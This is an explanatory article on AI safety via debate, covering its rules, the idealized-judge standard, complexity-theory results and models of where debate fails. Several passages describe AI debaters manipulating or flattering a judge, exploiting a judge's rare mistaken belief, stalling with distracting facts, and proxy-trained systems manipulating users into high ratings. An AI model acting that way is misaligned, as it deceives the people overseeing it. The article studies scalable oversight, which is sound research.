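# AI safety via debate as an approximation of an idealized judge

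## What is AI debate, and whose verdict is it meant to reach?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that the people training them cannot answer. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a human judge who knows less than they do, and the judge names a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They hypothesized that if both debaters play well enough, they will give honest information even about matters far beyond the judge's abilities. Irving and Askell (2019) wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the judge's verdict should approximate the answer the judge would give with full information, unlimited time and their biases corrected. The case for debate depends on how close a real judge, reading a real argument, can come to this idealized verdict.

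### Answers that are too hard to judge

Training a machine learning system requires someone or something to score its behaviour. For easy tasks, a person can show the system what to do, for example by labelling images or steering a robotic gripper until it picks up a block, and the system learns to imitate. People can also train a system on tasks they can judge but can't do well themselves, by rating its attempts. Geoffrey Irving gives the example of gymnastics in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He is bad at it, but he knows a graceful flip when he sees one.

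Both approaches fail once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of making economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network. You could adopt an economic policy and wait several years to see how the economy grew, but a system learns very slowly from feedback like that. People often score the system on a measurable proxy instead, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system trained hard enough on that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

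*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version of the problem, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes many small decisions, each with several plausible options. Some requirements are taken for granted, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up whichever is most surprising. Even an expert would find it very hard to check all this from the finished output.

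Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided, usually with help from AI. Debate is one of the main proposed methods. It grew out of work on another, amplification, in which a human answers a hard question by delegating subquestions to copies of the AI.

The competitive part of debate had a separate origin. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had been imagining a module to explain an AI's answers to people, then a second module to explain the explanations, and so on with no clear end, which felt to him like adding epicycles. Then AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, showed how strong an AI could become at a two-player game. If each module looked for flaws in the previous one's output, the series of modules became a two-player game too.

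### The rules of the debate game

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. One debater wins exactly when the other loses, and each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

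The judge also needs instructions, in ordinary language. The paper's sample is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Each debater picks the answer it expects to defend best, and both may pick the same one, whereas in a courtroom or a school debating contest someone has to argue the weaker case. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's arguments. Irving and colleagues want the judge to rule against a debater caught in a single misleading argument, however good its other arguments sound, while competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered. They admit that human judges may find this rule unintuitive, but without it debates would lose their attraction, which is that they don't have to cover everything.

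The answers can be long even though the statements are short. In Irving's example, each debater writes a book on metaethics, and they debate which book is better. If one book has a malicious argument in the middle, the other debater points to that passage, and the judge doesn't have to read the remaining three hundred pages.

The debates are used for training, with the learning algorithm reinforcing whichever debater wins the verdict. The same neural network can play both sides, as game-playing programs do when they practise against themselves. Since human time is expensive, a second model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, you can ask the system a question, take its opening answer and stop after step 2. The idea is that a debater that has learned which opening answers survive attack will give one of them even without an opponent.

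Irving mentioned two ways to use the trained system that take more computation or time. The system can play out, say, a thousand debates with itself before settling on an answer, or the user can judge a few debates to see what the disagreement is about. The quicker way is to accept the opening answer without a debate, but that answer is only as good as the training. If the debaters learned that a certain kind of misleading opening wins, the user gets that opening with no opponent to object to it.

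In 2018, language models could not sustain this kind of argument, so work on the game was mostly theoretical. Models now can, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on training them through debate, with a weaker model as the judge.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped reading here would side with Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then says the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

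The judge may well have felt sure at every stage, and would twice have been wrong about where the argument was going. So the debate stops when one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to decide.

Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii either, because Bob only had to beat Alaska, and he has. This would be a silly rule for friends planning a trip, who are supposed to learn from each other as they talk. But the designers care about the end of training, when each debater should open with its best answer.

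Alice and Bob could have had many other arguments. In one that Irving and Askell sketch, Alice objects that Bali is too hot, and Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, and Bob points out that it's January. Alaska loses again, arguably by more. If Alice is good enough at debate to predict which lines of argument will fail, then the fact that she chose the passport argument and lost is evidence that everything else she might have tried would also have lost. The judge has therefore learned something about the whole tree of possible arguments by reading only four lines.

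That inference depends heavily on Alice being a good debater. If she failed to think of the fatal objection to Bali, the judge learns very little about Bali from her defeat.

### Zero-sum games, optimal play and equilibrium

"Good" here has a technical meaning from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the judge has a 70% chance of picking Alice, Bob has a 30% chance, and anything that helps one of them hurts the other by the same amount. Chess is zero-sum, but trade isn't, because both sides can gain from it.

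Debate makes two systems compete, even though we hope both will be honest, because the trainer has no independent way to recognize the truth and so can't simply reward them both for telling it. Debaters who share a reward could settle on two statements that are consistent with each other but both false, whereas a debater in a zero-sum game gains by exposing the other's lie. Irving compares this with Go, where two players try to beat each other, yet over many games Go players as a whole have learned which moves are good.

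Optimal play means that each debater chooses the statements that give it the best chance of winning against the best possible reply. We can find it by reasoning backwards. Suppose the vacation debate consists of only the two opening answers, and the judge can reliably say which of any two destinations is better. If Alice names anything short of the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins. Knowing this, Alice names the best one. The judge therefore finds the best destination in the world by comparing at most two.

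An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game where the players take turns and can see everything, optimal play by both sides is an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues mostly talk about equilibria because they also consider versions in which both debaters speak at once, and because a network of limited capacity may in effect be playing with some of the information hidden from it. In the rest of the argument, "optimal play" and "equilibrium" both mean roughly how the debaters would play if training went as well as possible.

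Under these definitions, optimal play is whatever wins the judge's verdict, whether or not it is truthful. For example, if the judge always falls for flattery, a debater plays optimally by flattering the judge.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues need a further premise to conclude that debaters who are trying to win will be honest. Their central claim is that, for the debaters, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say this is an empirical matter, and it could hold in one setting and fail in another. Their complexity theory theorem about what optimal play can achieve with a limited but reliable judge gives some support, but it doesn't establish whether people are reliable enough.

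If the claim holds, they hope for three other things. At every equilibrium, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Ordinary training methods would get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. The resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained without safety measures, so developers would have little reason to prefer the unsafe kind.

The central claim is plausible because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute an example from computer science. One debater claims, falsely so far as anyone knows, that quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The honest debater asks for the algorithm. If the liar says only that there must be one somewhere, the answer sounds weak and the liar probably loses. If the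 liar makes one up, it contains a specific mistake, and the honest debater can ask about smaller and smaller pieces of the algorithm until the dispute is about a line of algebra that the judge can check.

Irving also gave an example in which lying is easier than refuting the lie. Alice says there are no black swans. Exactly one exists, and Bob could win by pointing to it, but he would have to search the entire planet and isn't strong enough to find it. The central claim therefore depends on both an opponent who can find the flaw and a judge who can recognize it when shown, and either could fail without the other.

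### The judge's opinion and the idealized verdict

Even if debate works and honest debaters win, it can be hard to say what the right verdict is. It's clear enough for a question about algebra, but much less clear for "Should we interview Eve?" or "What should we do?", where the answer depends on what people value. Irving and Askell discuss what "right" means in such cases.

*AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) starts with why asking people questions and treating their answers as correct can go wrong. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They also lack knowledge, and deciding whether an injury resulted from malpractice, for example, may require knowing a lot of medicine and law. They can only do so much reasoning, so they can't design the best transit system in their heads. According to OpenAI's post announcing the paper, people's judgements of how wrong an action is can also change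 depending on whether the question includes the word "morally".

Irving and Askell think the idea of a right answer is still meaningful in these cases. Suppose someone points out a person's biases in a way that helps the person avoid them, and the person has access to all the knowledge in the world and can think for an arbitrarily long time. One could then define alignment as "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Irving and Askell equate this with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgements and principles fit together after full reflection. Irving said more loosely in the interview that an AI should do what humans want "even if we understood all of the consequences".

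A hiring experiment that Irving and Askell cite shows how the idealized verdict can differ from the judge's unaided opinion. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomizing whether the name at the top sounded white or African American. Applicants with white-sounding names got more callbacks on otherwise identical résumés. If the standard is the employers' unaided opinion, an AI that learns to discriminate in the same way is exactly right. By the standard of the idealized verdict, it has copied the employers' mistake, because most people, once they noticed the discrimination, would agree that the name shouldn't matter.

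The definition can't be used directly as a training method, because nobody can think forever or know everything. Debate is the proposed substitute. A person with unlimited time would consider every argument on the question. In a debate, two trained opponents search for the arguments that would make the most difference, so the judge has to read only those. In the hiring case, a debater could warn the judge not to be swayed by the name and to look at the applicant's education and experience. Irving and Askell wanted to test whether real judges would listen, and they thought debate might amplify the bias.

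The idealized verdict is still some person's verdict. Irving and Askell aim at what people consider good rather than what might be good in some objective and universal sense, because the latter isn't available as a training target. They write mainly about one person's values because that is already hard enough. They expect different people and cultures to disagree even at reflective equilibrium. In those cases, they would want the AI to notice the disagreement and either choose something reasonable on both views or return the question to humans for further deliberation. They also say it's unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans.

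The assumption that better reasoning can be explained connects the ordinary judge, who reads the transcript, to the imaginary one, who has unlimited time. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he doesn't expect there to be "magic in decision making". If someone very smart has a better way to answer a question, he expects that they could explain it to him without his having to take it on faith. He granted that the explanation might be very difficult to give, and that it might be a rationalization rather than the real reasons.

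## Why would optimal play lead a limited judge to the right answer?

Irving and colleagues picture a tree made up of the arguments on a question, the objections to them, the replies to those objections and so on. The question is the root, each possible statement is a branch, and each complete debate is one path from the root to a tip. The judge reads only one path. The main argument for debate is that if strong enough opponents chose this path, it is evidence about the whole tree.

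### One path through the tree

The tree of possible debates is far too big to read. If a debater had ten sensible things to say at each turn, there would be ten billion ten-statement debates. The right answer can depend on any of them, because one overlooked reply may overturn everything before it.

One path might still be enough because the winner from each position can be worked out backward from the tips, where the debate is over and the judge picks a winner. One statement before the end, the debater about to speak picks a tip where they win, if there is one, which settles who wins from that position. The same reasoning settles the position one statement earlier, and so on back to the root. One debater, say Bob, therefore has a winning position at the start. If he plays optimally, he stays in winning positions whatever Alice says, so the verdict at the tip they reach is the verdict of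 the whole tree.

In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) describe a player's strategy as a tree with one prepared reply to each possible move by the opponent. The two players' strategies share exactly one complete path, which is the debate.

As in the vacation debate, the path is good evidence only if the debaters are good at choosing it.

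The board game Go works the same way. Suppose AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go far better than people do, shows you a move. You can't tell whether the move is good unless you are roughly as strong as AlphaZero. But you can ask a second copy for the best countermove, then ask the first for its reply, and continue until the game ends. Even a novice can then count the score. Irving and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero can already be seen as a debate system, with the rules of Go replacing the human judge. They add that an amateur who can't evaluate any of the moves in a game between two professionals can still guess that the winner is probably the better player.

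Debates can be short because they don't branch. Long arguments are usually long because they cover many subarguments, and a debate only has to cover the one in dispute. Other arguments are long chains in which each step depends on the one before, but the debaters can shorten these too. Alice states what the chain has established by its midpoint, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on the half he chose. Ten rounds are enough to narrow a thousand steps to one.

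### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues made this precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program, H, which reads a statement and outputs true or false. H has to run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² or n³ for an input of length n. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so complexity theorists use "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The debaters have no limit on computation.

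Without debaters, H has to answer the question q directly, so a trainer can only use H to answer questions that a polynomial-time program can solve. Complexity theorists call this set of problems P.

Now suppose Alice offers a statement x and H checks it. The answer to q is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x) is true. This gives NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, however hard they are to find. For example, filling in a very large sudoku may take far too long, but you can check a completed grid in one pass.

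If Bob can reply to Alice's statement x with a statement y, the answer is yes when there is an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. The vacation question has this form if H can compare two destinations, because Alice needs a destination that beats any Bob can name.

Each further statement adds a "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀) at the front of the formula.

| Statements | Condition for a yes | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
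|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n, fixed in advance | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The classes with a fixed number of statements together make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements may grow with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, and running a simulation for exponentially many steps if its state stays small. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but nearly all complexity theorists think it is much larger.

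Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves the problem. The proof uses a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem has a formula of the kind in the last row of the table. Alice picks the "there is" statements, Bob picks the "for all" statements, and H is the judge.

The halving trick explains why the textbook theorem is true. Suppose a program uses little memory but runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and Alice claims that it ends with "yes". A snapshot of the program's memory is short enough to write down, so she writes down the one from halfway through. If her claim is false, then either the program doesn't get from the start to her snapshot, or it doesn't get from her snapshot to "yes". Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After 100 rounds,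 they are arguing about two snapshots a single step apart, and H can check that step.

Debates of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE either, because a computer could explore the whole tree one path at a time while storing little more than the current path.

Complexity theorists had worked out most of this decades earlier. They study refereed games, which *Short Quantum Games* describes as contests in which two provers with unlimited computing power try to convince a verifier, who enforces the rules and announces the winner. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) credits Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing that a referee can decide any PSPACE problem through a game of perfect information, where both players see everything. Feige and Kilian later showed that referees who can hide information from the players can decide all problems solvable in exponential time. Irving and colleagues added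 the idea of using such a game as a training signal for AI, with a person as the referee. They use the perfect-information version, so both sides see every statement.

### Counting primes by halving

There are six prime numbers up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge can add small numbers and tell whether a given number is prime, but can't count all the primes.

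Alice also has to say how many of her seven primes are 8 or less. She says four, which is true, and this commits her to three between 9 and 16. The two counts must add up to her false total, so at least one of them must be false too. Bob challenges the false count, and Alice has to split that range again.

| Range | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
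| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge notices that 9 is 3 times 3, so Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes up to 8, but then Bob would have challenged that count instead. If she had said six at the start and given true counts at every step, Bob would have had no false half to challenge, so her optimal opening is the true answer.

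Sixteen numbers took four halvings, and all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take a hundred. The judge still only does some addition and tests one number at the end. Getting the exact count directly would take around 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion, with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. Bob has to know the true counts to pick the right half each time, which he can do because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

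The same protocol can settle a dispute about a deterministic simulation of a trillion steps in about forty rounds. It's clumsier for statistics. Checking the average of a million measurements is a simple question, but the debaters would need about twenty rounds of halving the data, and the judge would have to understand which subset they meant each time.

### How little the judge has to read

Even a polynomial-time judge may have to read every statement and then do a long calculation about them, which a person might not have time for. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to always reach the right verdict, given optimal play by the honest side. This number includes bits of the question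 as well as the transcript, and the judge may use each bit to decide where to look next.

The main tool is cross-examination, where one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single mistake in it. For example, suppose the answer is computed by a circuit of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, looks up three bits in Alice's list (the gate's two inputs and its output), and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one gate must fail this check, because a circuit in which every gate works gives the right answer. With s gates, Bob's number takes log₂(s) bits, so the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits in total, or 33 bits for a circuit of a billion gates.

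Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the same trick to the judge. By Theorem 1, every PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. That judge can be written as a circuit of at most nᶜ gates, where n is the length of the question and c is a constant. After the debate, Alice writes out everything this judge would compute on reading it. Bob points to one gate, and a second judge checks only that gate. The second judge reads log₂(nᶜ) + 3 = c·log₂(n) + 3 bits, so the amount it reads grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

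They also prove the converse, so the problems a judge can decide by reading logarithmically many bits are exactly PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means the judge may also use a cheat sheet of polynomial length that is the same for all questions of a given length. A judge who reads ℓ bits, one after another, always starts at the same place. The first bit can send the judge to either of two places, the first two bits to any of four, and so on, so there are fewer than 2^ℓ places the judge could look at. If ℓ is a·log₂(n), that is fewer than nᵃ places. The debaters can leave out the rounds the judge could never look at, which makes the debate polynomially long, and the cheat sheet can list what the judge should do after each possible sequence of bits.

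The counting argument also gives a minimum number of bits the judge must read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, as it does when you ask whether a string has an even number of ones, the judge must be able to read any of them, which requires reading at least log₂(n) bits in a debate. A judge who flips coins and may err a third of the time must still read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

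In 1995, Condon and colleagues proved a result that sounds even better. They imagined a voter who has time for only a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates. With the right debate format, this voter can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate. This is compatible with the previous result because reading the question doesn't count toward that number, and the voter accepts some chance of being wrong. Drucker later showed in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* how to keep such debates short.

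Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs only about 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is somewhat optimistic, because 20 is the minimum (log₂ of a million) and their upper bound also contains the constant c. If the original judge's circuit has n² gates, the lazy judge needs up to 43 queries, which is still remarkably few.

More importantly, they count only what the judge reads. The transcript itself may be enormous, and the debaters who write it have unlimited computing power. Alice also has to write out the judge's own computation gate by gate, and nobody has a circuit diagram of a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the effort of asking a human about values and the case where the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't exploit.

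A person may also find it hard to judge a few fragments out of context. Irving and colleagues considered a debate of 100 statements whose judge can only follow three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such debates can still decide any problem in PSPACE, just as an amateur can referee Go by checking each move against the rules and then looking at the final score. But Irving and colleagues suspected that people who judged this way would be weaker or make more mistakes.

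### From the theorem to a human judge

Irving and colleagues wrote that their complexity arguments "are analogies only". They didn't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE, but the theorem gave them hope that, in principle, such systems would be limited by the capacity of the models and the ability to train them, rather than by the feedback people can give.

Theorem 1 assumes a judge chosen to suit the problem. For prime counting, that judge can add and test for primes. In AI training, the judge is whoever is available. If that judge is unsuitable, optimal play still produces a definite answer, but it may answer a different question from the one posed.

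Suppose the judge believes that 9 is prime and is right about every other number. Alice now wins by falsely claiming that there are seven primes up to 16. She splits her counts as in the table, and whichever halves Bob challenges, they arrive at a number where the judge agrees with her. If she had truthfully said six, Bob would have challenged the halves containing 9 until they reached it, she would have said it wasn't prime, and the judge would have ruled against her. Optimal play therefore leads to the answer seven, which is how many numbers up to 16 this judge thinks are prime.

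One wrong belief was enough, and would have been even among all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰. If you checked Alice's work at random, you would almost never find such a rare mistake, but an optimal debater looks for it. The judge therefore has to be right wherever the debaters can steer the argument, which is much harder than being right on average. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the judges in their model are "limited but free of error".

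They also argued that the theorem points to a threshold of judging ability above which practically the only limit is the debaters' capacity, and that the open question is whether humans are above it. For formal problems the threshold is low. A mechanical procedure translates any PSPACE problem into one standard kind of formula, and after the debaters have filled in all its variables, the judge only has to work out whether it is true, which a patient person could do with a pencil. But no procedure translates "Should we interview Eve?" into such a formula, so the person's own judgement has to take the place of H.

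Later models handle this by treating the human as an oracle, a black box that answers small questions inside a larger program. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Most of the plan is routine, such as searching for studies and running a standard statistical analysis. But the plan also excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding which flaws are clear requires human judgement. According to Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, such models assume that some expensive program with access to the human oracle would give the right answer if anyone ran it in full. Debate is a way to get that answer while skipping nearly all of the program's steps.

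The question must then break down into steps that a person can judge. One argument that this is always possible relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which claims that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, breaking the AI's reasoning into human-sized steps makes it at most polynomially longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* concedes that a polynomial increase can still make the reasoning hopelessly long. If the increase were cubic, a million steps for the AI would become a billion billion for the human.

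Sometimes people can check a step without understanding it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters argue over a proof thousands of pages long, and Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The dispute may come down to a single inference, such as that a certain "free functor" is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge with basic mathematics can see that this follows without knowing what a functor is. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she said this was the first mistake.

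A debate follows one line of argument, but people often reason by weighing several kinds of evidence together. To handle this, one debater can summarize the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations simply add up. Irving and colleagues weren't sure that it works otherwise, or that debaters could make much use of concepts that people can't formalize.

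A real debate also has a length limit, whereas the theorem allows as many rounds as the problem needs. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by arguing that a question is too hard to settle in the time available. For example, a debate about who wins a certain board game might be limited to 100 moves. Alice says that the game will go on too long to tell. They play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, she has shown that the debate is too short to settle the question. The judge needs to balance such claims against definite answers, because debates would be useless if "nobody can know" always won.

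Even when a question breaks down into small steps, the judge has to get those steps right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separately assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough over the relevant range of questions. Theorems about the game can't establish this, because they take the human's answers as given.

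The debaters also have to be good enough and evenly matched. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. Truthfulness seems less of a problem in the setting of Theorem 1, because one side of a yes-or-no question is always correct and wins under optimal play, but equal ability still has to be assumed.

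*How to Avoid Debate* proposes using one model instead of two. This is possible in principle because a single prover can also convince a verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem, a classic result recalled in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010). But the older single-prover methods stop working when the computation consults an oracle, such as human judgement, so *How to Avoid Debate* has to develop new ones. Debate handles a black-box judge better because when Alice and Bob disagree about how a human would answer a small question, they can ask the human.

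Even if all of these conditions hold, the outcome could still differ from the idealized verdict. In the oracle models, the aim is to give an AI the same incentives it would have if unlimited human judgement were available, meaning that the human could answer every small question in the program. This provides a very large amount of the judge's ordinary judgement, but the idealized verdict also requires full information and the correction of biases. A recruiter who unknowingly marks down certain names will keep doing so however many times they are asked, and a program that adds up the answers will return the same prejudice. To reach the idealized verdict, the program itself would have to include the warnings, missing facts and second thoughts that would change the recruiter's mind.

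## When does a debate give the answer a fully informed judge would give?

A real judge can miss the idealized verdict through bias, lack of time or lack of facts. Lack of facts is the easiest to study, because we can write down exactly what a rational judge would conclude if they knew everything and compare that with what they conclude after a debate.

A debate can lead the judge to the fully informed answer if the debaters have room to reveal everything. Economists model this with informed "senders" who try to sway a "receiver" who has to make a choice. In one case in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), two senders want opposite choices, and either can prove the full facts at no cost. The receiver then makes the fully informed choice in every equilibrium, because the sender who gains from that choice can reveal everything. But *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*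 (2020) cites some models in which competition makes senders disclose more and others in which it makes them disclose less.

AI debate is meant for questions with far too many relevant facts to reveal, so the interesting case is the short debate.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple model of short debates, which they call feature debate. It works like this:

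1. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. If the question is about a house, one feature might be how dry the cellar is and another how quiet the street is at night.
2. The question asks for the value of some function f of these features, also between 0 and 1, such as how well the house would suit you.
3. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them.
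4. The judge starts with correct probabilities for every combination of features. After seeing the 2N revealed features, the judge estimates f by its expected value given those features.
5. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins, by the difference between the two distances.

Suppose Alice answers 0.9, Bob answers 0.4, and the judge ends at 0.7. Alice is 0.2 away from the judge's value and Bob is 0.3 away, so Alice wins by 0.1. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of f. If the true value for the house is 0.5, the error is 0.4.

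The debaters can't lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by assuming the judge can check one feature per debate, so a liar would lose as soon as the opponent pointed to the lie. But the debaters can choose which true features to reveal, and the judge ignores this choice, updating on each feature as if it had been chosen at random.

Whoever speaks last has an advantage, so optimal play can lead to two different final estimates, one for each speaking order. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are all those between these two estimates. The debate is therefore sure to give the true answer only if both estimates equal the true value.

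A debate always gives the answer a fully informed judge would give when f depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal every relevant feature alone. When f depends on N + 1 features, this is no longer guaranteed, and the worst-case error is 1, the maximum possible.

### Unfair questions and stalling

Some questions take more facts to answer truthfully than to answer falsely. Suppose a rocket is ready to launch only if ten systems all work, and the judge thinks each has a 50% chance of working. In fact they all work. Alice says the rocket is ready, Bob says it isn't, and each has three turns. Alice reveals three working systems. Bob reveals irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the paint. Seven systems are still unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the rocket is ready at 1 in 128, and Bob wins.

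A less literal judge would have noticed that Bob talked about paint when he needed only one broken system to prove his case. If Bob had known of one, he would have mentioned it. So this failure comes partly from the judge ignoring why the debaters chose their evidence.

In *Debates and Decisions* (2000), the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein model a listener who must choose between two options. Each of five equally important aspects favours one option or the other, which gives 32 possible cases, and the right choice is the option that most aspects favour. There is only time for two arguments. Suppose only one debater speaks, and he has to show two aspects that favour his option. If any two are enough to persuade the listener, the listener chooses wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two aspects favour that option.

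The listener can do better by dividing the aspects into two groups, say 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and accepting a pair of arguments only if both come from the same group. A speaker with three aspects in his favour can always offer such a pair, because at least two of them must be in the same group, but a speaker with only two often can't. This leaves four mistakes, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule with a single speaker leaves fewer. The best rules overall have the debaters speak one after the other. The grouping has nothing to do with the subject of the debate, and the listener sometimes has to reject two true arguments because they come from different groups. I doubt many people would judge this way without instruction.

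Debaters can also stall. Say Bob reveals that an engineer found a crack in the rocket's fuel tank. A crack was so unlikely that the judge had hardly considered it, but now the launch looks hopeless. Alice has to use a turn to reveal that the crew replaced the tank. The judge then returns to the view they held before Bob spoke, but fewer turns remain. If Bob has enough similar problems to reveal, or if Alice needs several turns to explain each one, the debate ends while the judge still thinks the launch is hopeless. Bob's statements are all true, and making them is his optimal strategy with this judge.

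### The parity of ten bits

The hardest questions for feature debate are those where the judge learns nothing about the answer until they have every fact. Suppose the question is whether ten random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, contain an odd number of ones. Alice and Bob have three turns each, so the judge sees at most six bits. The unseen bits are as likely to make the total odd as even, so the judge stays at 50%, and would do so even after seeing nine bits. The best answer for both debaters is "50%", and the error is one half whichever answer is true.

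Reading Bob's motives doesn't help here as it did with the rocket, because a single bit favours neither side.

The problem gets worse if 1s are rare. Suppose each of the ten bits has only a 1% chance of being a 1, but all ten happen to be 1s. Each time a debater reveals another 1, the judge thinks it is probably the last. The judge is therefore over 90% sure that the total is odd, then over 90% sure that it is even, and so on until the debate stops, so whoever speaks last wins.

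Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate. If the answer still swings back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order. If this makes a large difference to the result, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a stable result doesn't show that the debate is close to the truth. In the fair bits example, the judge stays at 50% in either order, and in the rocket example, Bob wins in either order.

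The parity question becomes easy once debaters can make claims about groups of bits as well as reveal individual bits. They can use the same method that settled the dispute about prime numbers. Suppose the bits are 1011001011, which include six ones, and Alice falsely claims that the number of ones is odd.

Alice has to say whether each half is odd or even. She says the first half, 10110, is odd, which is true. To get an odd total, she then has to say the second half, 01011, is even, which is false because it has three ones. Bob challenges it. Alice splits it into 01 and 011 and says both are odd, so Bob challenges 011. She splits that into 0 and 11 and says 11 is odd. Bob challenges again, and she says the two bits are 1 and 0. The judge looks at the second bit, sees a 1, and rules against her.

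The judge has looked at one of the ten bits. That bit alone gives no information about whether the total is odd or even, so the judge of a feature debate would still be at 50%. Here it decides the question because Alice's whole answer depended on her claim about that bit. If the total had been odd, she could have described every group truthfully, and Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

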